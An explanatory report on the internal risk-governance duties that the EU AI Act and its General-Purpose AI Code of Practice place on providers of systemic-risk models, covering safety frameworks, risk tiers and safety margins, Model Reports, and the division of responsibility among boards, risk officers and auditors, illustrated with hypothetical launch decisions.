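# Internal risk management and governance duties for providers of systemic-risk AI models

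## What are systemic-risk models, and what does it mean to govern their risks inside a company?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of data, that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and software, summarising documents and operating other programs. A handful of companies build the most capable of these models, and governments have begun to regulate how those companies handle the dangers. The rules require companies to test and protect their models. They also cover who may accept a risk on the company's behalf, who has the authority to object, who checks the work, and what the board of directors and the regulator are told. Risk managers call these decision-making and reporting arrangements risk governance. Banks have had to maintain them for decades, and AI companies began to face comparable expectations in August 2025, when the European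 Union's AI Act started to apply to their models.

### Which models the law covers

The AI Act is a 2024 EU regulation that covers many kinds of AI products. Its chapter on general-purpose models places the heaviest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a company is a provider even if it gives the model away.

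The legal definition of systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Easier access to biological weapons is a standard example.

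High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown at any given time, so the category changes as the field advances. To make it usable, the legislators added a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one elementary sum or multiplication. A chip doing a million billion of them every second without pause would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, which is why developers train such models on thousands of chips at once.

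Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds it may argue that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing such risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria for designation include the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

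A company can estimate training computation before the model exists, but it is only a rough guide to danger because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Article 51 therefore requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The threshold is still 10^25 operations in the consolidated text of July 2026, though the Commission describes it as under review. The Commission's marker for a general-purpose model of any sort is 10^23, a hundred times lower, and the American state laws start at 10^26, ten times higher. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies above the European threshold at roughly 5 to 15.

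### The same words in banking

"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in finance. EU financial law defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. The typical case is contagion, in which one bank fails, the banks that lent to it take losses and stop lending, and the trouble spreads to connected institutions that were sound.

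Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, compares the two senses of systemic risk. Financial systemic risk arises within a network of institutions and markets, whereas much of the risk from AI models arises from interactions between a model and society. It doesn't require a chain of failing companies; a single model that helped someone attack a power grid would be enough. Carey also observes that financial crises are well documented, especially the 2008 crisis, while the harms the AI Act targets remain largely speculative and diffuse.

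This difference matters for any rules borrowed from bank regulation. A bank that governs its own risks well protects itself first, and the public benefits because the bank survives. An AI provider could stay solvent while its model seriously harmed people who had never dealt with it. Its shareholders' interest in the company's survival is therefore a weaker reason for caution than it is at a bank, at least until the damage costs the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

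### Four duties, and almost nothing about organisation

Article 55(1) of the AI Act contains the special duties. Providers of systemic-risk models must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents, without undue delay, to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
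- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack.

Under RGPD's *Article 55*, the duty to assess and mitigate covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, so a provider must start considering them before launch.

The four duties, however, barely cover how a provider organises itself. They do not require a responsible executive, a board committee or an internal auditor, and they set no rule for disagreements between the safety team and the product team. The wording would not obviously forbid a provider from assigning all four duties to one junior employee who reports to the head of sales. A regulator that argued such a company cannot mitigate risks adequately would have to prove it from the results, after the fact.

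The more detailed expectations come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it. Ten of its twelve commitments are in the Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on), which applies only to systemic-risk models. Signatories promise to write and follow a safety framework, which is a policy for assessing, accepting and reducing severe risks. They also make promises about how they organise themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists clear roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, as well as adequate resources, a healthy risk culture and protection for whistleblowers.

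### How binding is the Code?

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties bind every provider of a systemic-risk model. Following the Code is one way for a provider to show that it meets those duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

Signing the Code of Practice mostly gives a provider predictability. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission committed to focusing its enforcement against signatories on whether they keep to the Code. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Following a harmonised European standard would put a provider on firmer legal ground, with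 a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers. The Code serves in the interim, until standards bodies produce one.

A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must, under Article 55(2), demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, concludes from them that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. If he is right, the Office is applying the Code even to providers that refused to sign it, although Article 55(2), on its face, only requires alternatives to satisfy the Act. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers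 before the Office, but this is one practitioner's reading and no court has tested it.

### Who signed, and who did not

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies on the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the model rules took effect. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 companies. Eight had left, including Lawise, Accexible and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission does not explain the departures on that page, and none of the eight is a leading developer.

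The number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage, because many have no systemic-risk model and the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to them for now. The few companies that matter most here are each in one of three positions.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only Safety and Security | xAI |
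| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, among others |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced its partial signature in July 2025. In the statement that The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* carried, the company declared its support for AI safety. It objected to other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation, and to the copyright provisions as overreach. For transparency and copyright it must therefore show compliance by other means. On safety governance it has made the same promises as Google or OpenAI.

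Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures going far beyond the scope of the AI Act. His complaint was general, but the governance commitments are a fair place to test it, because the Code covers boards and risk officers in some detail and Article 55 doesn't mention them. But Article 56 expressly calls for codes of practice to cover the procedures for assessing and managing systemic risk, and a procedure needs people with assigned responsibilities, which seems enough to justify some organisational content. Whether it justifies every detail is harder to say, though since the Code is voluntary, this matters little unless the AI Office expects companies that refuse to sign to meet those details anyway.

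In July 2026 Meta signed a separate European code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content and has no bearing on systemic risk (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

### A launch decision

Suppose a company has finished a new model and announced a release date. Its testers find that the model can coach a person with little training through several steps of producing a dangerous pathogen. Engineers build a filter for such requests, and it stops most attempts in a second round of tests.

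The steps described so far reduce risk by technical means, first measuring what the model can do and then making harm less likely. Someone must still decide whether "most" is good enough. That could be the executive who promised the release date, or a committee that must first hear from a risk officer who does not work for that executive. If the risk officer objects and is overruled, the objection may or may not reach the directors before the release. Someone who had no part in the tests may have checked that they followed the company's written policy, or everyone may have taken the testers' word for it. These are matters of governance, and they could lead two companies with the same model, filter and test results to opposite decisions.

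Governance does not improve the filter, and even a well-run committee will make bad decisions if its test results are bad. But governance is unusually important in this field because providers set much of the standard themselves. Carey criticises the AI Act for delegating key decisions about systemic risk to private companies. The Code narrows that freedom somewhat by requiring signatories to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Yet each signatory still writes and justifies its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable. In the example, the company that wants to launch also wrote the rule about launching, so it matters who inside the company applies the rule and whether anyone can stop them from bending it.

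### The two functions of a management body

The Code refers to the top of the company as the "management body", a term from EU banking law. It means the organ, or organs, with the power to set the company's strategy and overall direction. The term is deliberately abstract because company law differs between countries. A large German company has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the management board, and no one may sit on both. An American or British company normally has a single board of executives and outside directors.

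Lawmakers account for different board structures by referring to functions. The management body runs the business and makes daily decisions in its executive function, and it oversees and can challenge those decisions in its supervisory function. In Germany, each function has its own board. On a single board, the supervisory function belongs mainly to the non-executive directors, who hold no management job in the company and often work through audit or risk committees.

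In the launch example, the chief executive performs the executive function by approving the release, while the outside directors perform the supervisory function by asking why the risk officer objected. The two functions are harder to separate when the chief executive also dominates the board, and a rule that requires only "board approval" would not address this. A rule that names the supervisory function at least makes clear that the people who want the launch cannot be its only reviewers.

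### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model is the most widespread scheme for dividing up risk work below the board. Its exact origin is unclear, but it developed in finance and internal auditing. In 2011 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, described "three lines of defence" as common practice in banking. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, adopted the scheme in a 2013 position paper. It revised the scheme in 2020 and dropped the word "defence", reasoning that managing risk also helps an organisation reach its goals.

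The first line consists of the people who take risks by doing the company's business. In an AI company, these are the research, engineering and product teams. They own the risk, which means they must keep it within the limits and answer for any failure to do so.

The second line consists of specialists in risk management, compliance and security who both help and challenge those teams. In a bank, they typically report to a chief risk officer, a senior executive who doesn't run any of the business that creates the risk. To be useful, they need to know enough to argue with the engineers and be independent enough to do so.

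Internal auditors form the third line and make no decisions about the product. They examine whether the other two groups follow the company's policies and whether those policies are adequate. They report to the board so that executives cannot suppress their findings. This independent, evidence-based assessment is called assurance, and external auditors and regulators can add to it.

In the launch example, the product team owns the pathogen risk, a risk officer challenges the claim that the filter is enough, and an internal auditor later checks whether that challenge took place. AI companies fit the scheme imperfectly. The researchers who measure a model's dangerous capabilities often design its safeguards too, so it is not obvious whether they take risks or challenge them. The 2020 version of the scheme allows companies to blend first- and second-line roles, which suits small firms, but requires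 internal audit to stay independent of management.

### The instruments and their dates

Four sets of rules or promises now bear on how these companies govern risk, as of December 2026:

- **EU AI Act.** The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026; as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, the postponement in it concerns high-risk AI systems, a different category.
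- **The Code of Practice.** Published on 10 July 2025, and voluntary.
- **State laws in the United States.** California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own law, SB 315.
- **White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control, from internal monitoring up to an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December on first deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.

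## What must a provider's safety framework contain, and when must it hold a model back?

A company that signs the Code promises to write down in advance how it will make launch decisions. Four of the Code's ten safety commitments govern those decisions. Commitment 1 requires the company to write a safety framework that applies across its systemic-risk models. Commitment 4 requires it to use the framework to judge whether a given model's risks are acceptable. Commitment 7 requires it to justify that judgement to the AI Office in a Model Report, and Commitment 10 requires it to keep records and, in some cases, to publish summaries.

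### What goes into the framework

Measure 1.1 calls for a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, including any processes that it has only planned. The framework must also contain:

- trigger points, meaning the moments in a model's life at which the company will run extra, quick evaluations, with reasons for choosing them;
- acceptance criteria, the rules by which the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers (measurable levels, defined mainly by what a model can do);
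- the safeguards that the company would need at each tier;
- a forecast of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- an account of whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, and by what process;
- the allocation of responsibility for managing the risks;
- the procedure for updating the framework.

The trigger points protect the company from surprises at the end of training. The company may define them by time, training computation, stage of development or who has access to the model. It could, for instance, run a set of automated tests each time the training computation doubles. These quick tests need not meet the Code's standard for full evaluations, but if they find something worrying, the company must look more closely or bring the full assessment forward. In any case, it must complete a full assessment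 before it puts the model on the market. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies must repeat the process at every major deployment decision, such as a significant update.

The forecast serves a similar purpose on a longer timescale. A company that expects to reach the next tier in eight months has eight months to build the safeguards for it. Without a forecast, it might not discover what it needs until the finished model is waiting for release, when a delay is most disruptive. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may draw on estimates they produce jointly.

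A company must explain whether a government has a say in its launches, but it does not have to give one a say. Its framework must also describe who holds the roles that Commitment 8 defines, as DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

The company must define risk tiers for the four risks that every signatory must consider. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities. The company may add other measures, such as a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

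The framework must include at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. Otherwise, a company whose model had reached the highest tier would have no limit left to apply and could not tell from the framework when the model had become even more dangerous.

Suppose a company measures the pathogen risk by giving people without laboratory training a set of planning tasks and letting them use the model. Tier 1 starts at 20% of tasks completed correctly and requires a filter on dangerous requests. Tier 2 starts at 50% and also requires the company to restrict the model's advanced biology functions to laboratories it has vetted. (The figures are invented; the Code contains none.) The participants complete 44% of the tasks correctly, which puts the model in tier 1.

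The Code also requires the company to add a safety margin in case the test result is too optimistic. The model might improve after the test, for example when the company connects it to new tools. The testers might have failed to draw out its full ability (under-elicitation). Users might also find a way around the safeguards. With a margin of ten percentage points, the company would treat 44% as 54% and apply the tier 2 safeguards, but a five-point margin would keep the model in tier 1 and the company could launch with only the filter.

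Samwald and colleagues required only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, so in this example the whole decision depends on a number that the company picks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often leave safety margins out when they apply their thresholds. Ziosi was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so she knows what the drafters expected.

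The company must judge each risk separately and then the overall risk of the model. A single unacceptable risk appears to be enough to stop the company from proceeding, since the Code requires every identified risk to be acceptable. It is less clear how several individually acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable overall risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often leave this out. Combining risks is difficult because there is no obvious common unit for a cyberattack's economic damage and the erosion of public trust.

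### When the company must hold the model back

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing a model, making it available or using it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must fix the problem before continuing. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

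A provider can therefore still release a model that reaches a high tier, but it must do more first. In the pathogen example, a tier 2 model could go on sale once the company had restricted the biology functions, tested the restriction and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The company may not launch the model with the filter alone and promise to add the restriction later.

The rule also covers models that a company uses only internally, because the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets access, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about those decisions than about public releases. But the deadlines for the full assessment and the Model Report depend on when the model goes on the market. A company could therefore use a model in its own research for months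 after only the quick evaluations at its trigger points, and the AI Office would receive no Model Report during that time. The company's promise not to proceed with unacceptable risk would still apply, but there would be little evidence of whether it was keeping that promise.

### Defending the decision in the Model Report

Measure 7.2 sets out the most important part of the Model Report. The company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders contributed to the decision. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

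This last requirement makes the company specify in advance what would prove it wrong. A company that relies on its pathogen filter might write that the justification fails if anyone finds a method that defeats the filter in more than 5% of attempts. If a researcher then publishes such a method, the company has to update the report and can hardly call the finding irrelevant. The requirement achieves more when the condition is specific. A condition such as "if our safeguards prove materially less effective" would leave the company far more room to argue that a finding doesn't matter.

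Much of the remaining content is evidence for the justification. The company must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and compare how risky the model is with safeguards in place to how risky it is when testers have drawn out its full abilities. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five samples of inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that the company can't pick the most flattering ones. It must also disclose the limitations of its safeguards, attach available reports from external evaluators and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

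Under Measure 7.5, the provider must use the report to tell the AI Office about anything in the model's development that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a training technique that makes powerful models much cheaper to build. A discovery like this could matter more than the model itself, because other developers might use it.

Such a justification resembles a safety case, which many safety-critical industries use to argue, with structured reasoning and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues doubt how well the method transfers to AI, because engineers developed it for mature technical systems whose hazards they could list. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and a long, well-organised document may make a company feel safer than it is. The Code requires failure conditions, but they reduce that problem only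 for failures the company can foresee.

### A release calendar

Suppose a company notifies the Commission of its first systemic-risk model on 3 May 2027, as Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires, and plans to launch the model on 11 June. Under the Code, it must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notification (by 31 May) and at least two weeks before the launch (by 28 May), so it has until 28 May. The framework is confirmed once it has received whatever approvals the company's own governance procedures require.

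| Date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2027 | Notify the Commission |
| 28 May 2027 | Have its framework confirmed |
| 4 June 2027 | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework, if it confirmed it on 28 May |
| 11 June 2027 | Launch, and provide the Model Report or an interim version |
| 2 July 2027 | Provide the full Model Report, if it used an interim one |
| 11 December 2027 | Provide an updated Model Report |
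| 11 June 2028 | Complete an assessment of its framework |

The dates for the framework and the full report follow from limits of five and fifteen business days, ignoring public holidays. Postponing the launch by a week would give the company only three more days for its framework, because 31 May would then be the earlier deadline. If the launch is more than six weeks after notification, the four-week limit sets the framework deadline. A company that notifies the Commission during training may therefore have to finish its framework long before it has a product to sell.

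The evaluations also have to fit into this schedule. The Code's appendix on testing, reproduced on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. To finish before 11 June, the company would have to start by 14 May. If it started that late and the tests showed an unacceptable risk, it would have no time to build a better safeguard and run a second round of the same length. The company may reuse the parts of an assessment that remain valid, which shortens a second round. But a launch plan with room for only one round puts pressure on everyone involved to pass the model the first time.

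The AI Office doesn't approve the launch, but it receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may instead send an interim report containing the justification and the changes to the risk landscape. It may then send most of the test evidence up to three weeks later, when the public is already using the model.

After the launch, the company must update the Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Possible grounds include a serious incident, a near miss or a substantial change in how people use the model. If the company plans to change the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every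 six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or the company will release a more capable model within a month.

The yearly framework assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company examines whether its processes suit its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. For adherence, it records each time it departed from the framework and why, and draws up a plan if this might happen again. It must carry out the assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is failing. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the framework and its updates but does not mention the assessment, so the Office might have to ask before it learned that a company had broken its own rules.

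### Records, summaries and a lighter regime

Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep detailed documentation on the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after launch, and to make it available to the AI Office on request. The company must also keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk. If it relies on a method as best practice or state of the art, it must be able to explain that choice.

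Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company could read "necessary" narrowly and publish very little, although the summaries must at least outline the results and the safeguards.

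A company has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, its benchmark scores are no higher than the earlier model's (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and no other known difference materially raises the risk. The company then need not publish a summary of the Model Report and, if the comparison holds for every identified risk, need not provide the six-monthly updates.

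The earlier model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but the Code exempts models that were on the market before its publication. Such a model can serve as the standard of safety without having been assessed under the Code, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. If the model loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, according to the text Zacherl reproduces.

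### Who decides how much risk is too much?

The Code does not define an acceptable risk. A company must justify its own criteria by explaining how they ensure that the risks are acceptable, which is close to circular. Several other duties depend on broad terms. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

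Other industries have firmer limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration sets that limit, not the airlines or manufacturers. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits apply to the probability of a harm, whereas an AI company's tiers mostly describe what a model can do, which shows that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. The likelihood also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well their targets can defend themselves.

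One argument for letting companies set their own risk thresholds is the lack of data. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accidents, but there is no comparable record for AI models that escape control or help to build weapons. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, considers numerical risk estimates the best practice but accepts that for some risks they would be unacceptably uncertain. Capability tests are simpler to run and avoid some of that uncertainty. A regulator that fixed a numerical threshold now might choose the wrong one, and companies would then work towards meeting it instead of towards safety. According to the memo, the variety of company approaches also encourages experiments.

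Broad terms can also become stricter over time without anyone amending the Code. If researchers find a better way to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, the term "state of the art" requires companies to adopt it. CSET considers the Code a minimum standard, but one that goes far beyond what companies were doing. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), also credits the Code with turning the Act's general duties into concrete standards.

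The argument against this flexibility is that it makes a company's broken promises very hard to prove. Some breaches would be obvious, such as a late framework, a missing forecast or a launch after the company had found the risk unacceptable. But suppose the company in the pathogen example moved tier 2 from 50% to 70%. It would still have a measurable tier that the model hadn't reached, and the AI Office would have to argue that 70% was inappropriate without any agreed figure to compare it with. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, which might have supplied such figures, and said not to expect any in the final text. It strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

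In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing the rules against definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what counts as safe, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and in Martino Lena's view nobody holds them accountable for those choices or requires the choices to be disclosed as such. The claim about disclosure seems too strong for signatories, who must describe how they decided to proceed and keep records of their key decisions. The paper is more persuasive on comparability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks cover similar risks but use different tiers, so a regulator can't simply compare their thresholds to find the laxest. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

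Another weakness is that many companies assess marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to some baseline, such as a competitor's product or their own previous release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites Microsoft's framework, which considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including openly released models. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But the baseline moves over many releases. If each new model adds 5% to the risk of the one before and every company accepts that as small, the risk will have grown by 63% after ten releases. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this could happen without anyone noticing. The Code requires criteria for the risks that stem from the model and for its overall risk, which suggests an absolute standard, but it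 does not expressly forbid a relative one.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, but said it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels. This is only modest evidence against the Code, because METR also warned that the sample might not fully comply and did not consider it state of the art, which Commitment 1 requires a framework to be. Still, the sample shows how easily a company could fill in the expected headings without settling whether its limits were strict enough.

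The immaturity of the science is a strong reason to let companies choose their testing methods, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies know their models best, and any tests a regulator prescribed today would soon be obsolete. Better tests might show that a model raises the annual chance of a deadly attack by one in a thousand, but they could not show whether the public should accept that increase. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of risk level an important political question that governments have so far left to the companies.

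The AI Office can still narrow that freedom under the Code. Companies must already estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though a word such as "moderate" is enough and their tiers need not use the estimates. The Office will therefore collect estimates from all the signatories and can compare them. The signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in accordance with the Office's guidance on the Act, so the Office could explain what makes a threshold or a margin "appropriate" without rewriting the text. The drafters urged the Office to issue guidance continuously and recommended regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Office could sensibly start with cyberattacks. Caputo and colleagues point out that organisations already report many attacks and that minor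 harms will probably appear before major ones, which would give the Office real incidents against which to check the companies' estimates.

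## Who inside the company must answer for systemic risk?

A safety framework achieves little unless specific people must apply it. Measure 8.1 of the Code's Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk among them. This division closely follows the Three Lines Model, with board oversight on top.

### Four responsibilities and five levels

In Measure 8.1, Samwald and colleagues distinguish four responsibilities:

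- oversight of the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk;
- ownership, which means managing the risks, running those processes and directing the response to serious incidents;
- support and monitoring, which means helping with the processes and checking how they work;
- assurance, which means giving the board or another independent body evidence on whether the processes are adequate.

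The company must allocate these responsibilities across five levels: the management body in its supervisory function (or another suitable independent body), the management body in its executive function, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external providers such as outside auditors. The last two apply only "if available", and the company may adapt the allocation to its structure and complexity.

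Taken alone, this part of the Measure requires little more than clear definitions of responsibility. A company that wrote down that its head of research both owns the risks and monitors them would have defined both responsibilities clearly. The Measure guards against this later by describing a standard arrangement. A company that adopts all of it, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure. A company that organises itself differently must be able to show the AI Office that its arrangement is good enough.

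### The arrangement that earns the presumption

| Responsibility | Standard arrangement | Lighter version for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Mainly one member of the board's supervisory side |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the business that creates the risk, such as the heads of research and product; managers below them answer for parts of it | None |
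| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run that business | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit, a sub-committee or similar, with an internal audit function or equivalent and, as appropriate, external assurance | The board's supervisory side periodically assesses the processes, for example by approving the framework assessment |

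The head of product controls the schedule, staff and design of the product, and can therefore reduce its risks. This is a reason to make that person the owner of those risks, though the choice may seem odd because they probably want the launch more than anyone. Ownership also makes it harder for the product team to treat safety as another department's problem.

The chief risk officer is meant to counter the owners' interest in launching. The Code requires this officer to assess risks and monitor the company's processes, and forbids the officer from also running research or product development. It does not give the officer a veto over launches or a right to speak to the directors without the chief executive's permission. A company can grant both in its own rules, but it can qualify for the presumption without doing so.

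Two of the Code's terms are unclear. The Code defines the management body as a corporate organ appointed under national law. Read literally, this would require the heads of research, product and risk at an American company with a single board to be directors, and few such executives are. The Code's examples include a vice president, so the term probably covers senior executives whether or not they sit on the board. The Code also allows an "independent body" to take the place of a board committee but doesn't specify how independent it must be, or from whom.

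The lighter version is for small and medium enterprises, which under the usual EU definitions have fewer than 250 employees, and small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both must also stay within financial limits. For these firms, the Code does not repeat the rule that the monitoring executive must stay out of research and product. That is understandable in a firm with four executives, but a model's danger does not depend on how many people its developer employs, and a firm that combined these roles would lose the most important separation in the arrangement.

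### Staff, money, information and computing power

Measure 8.2 requires the management body to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks of the company's models, and they include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The Code sets no minimum for any of them.

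Computing power matters because thorough testing means running a model many thousands of times, often on the same chips that the company needs to train its next model or serve customers. An executive who controls those chips can weaken a test without forbidding it, by putting it at the back of the queue. Access to information matters too, because a risk officer who sees only a summary of the results can't tell what it left out.

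### A disputed launch

In a hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 employees, too many for the lighter version, a risk committee of three outside directors oversees systemic risks. The head of research owns the risks while a model is in training or internal use, and the head of product owns them once the company prepares to release it. A biology lead under the head of research answers for what the model can do in biology. A chief risk officer with 30 staff monitors the whole process and reports to the chief executive. The head of internal audit reports to the risk committee.

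In the earlier pathogen example, participants using the model completed 44% of the tasks, and tier 2 starts at 50%. The head of product and the chief risk officer disagree about the safety margin, which the laboratory's framework leaves to be decided for each model. The head of product proposes five percentage points, so that the launch can go ahead with only a filter. The chief risk officer wants ten, because the participants had only two days with the model and a real attacker could take months.

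Measure 8.1 does not determine whose view prevails. Under the laboratory's own rules, the chief executive decides, but if she overrules the chief risk officer, the risk committee must hear both sides before the launch. She sides with the head of product. At the meeting, a director asks how the participants would have done with two weeks instead of two days. Nobody knows, so the committee asks for another test, which delays the launch by a month. This time the participants complete 49% of the tasks. Even a five-point margin now puts the model in tier 2, and the head of product restricts its advanced biology functions, as that tier requires.

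The extra test might also have produced 44% again. The company would then have lost a month of sales, and the two executives would still have disagreed about the margin. Either way, the directors would have known about the disagreement before the public could use the model. The head of internal audit can later check whether the objection reached the directors in time and with the right figures.

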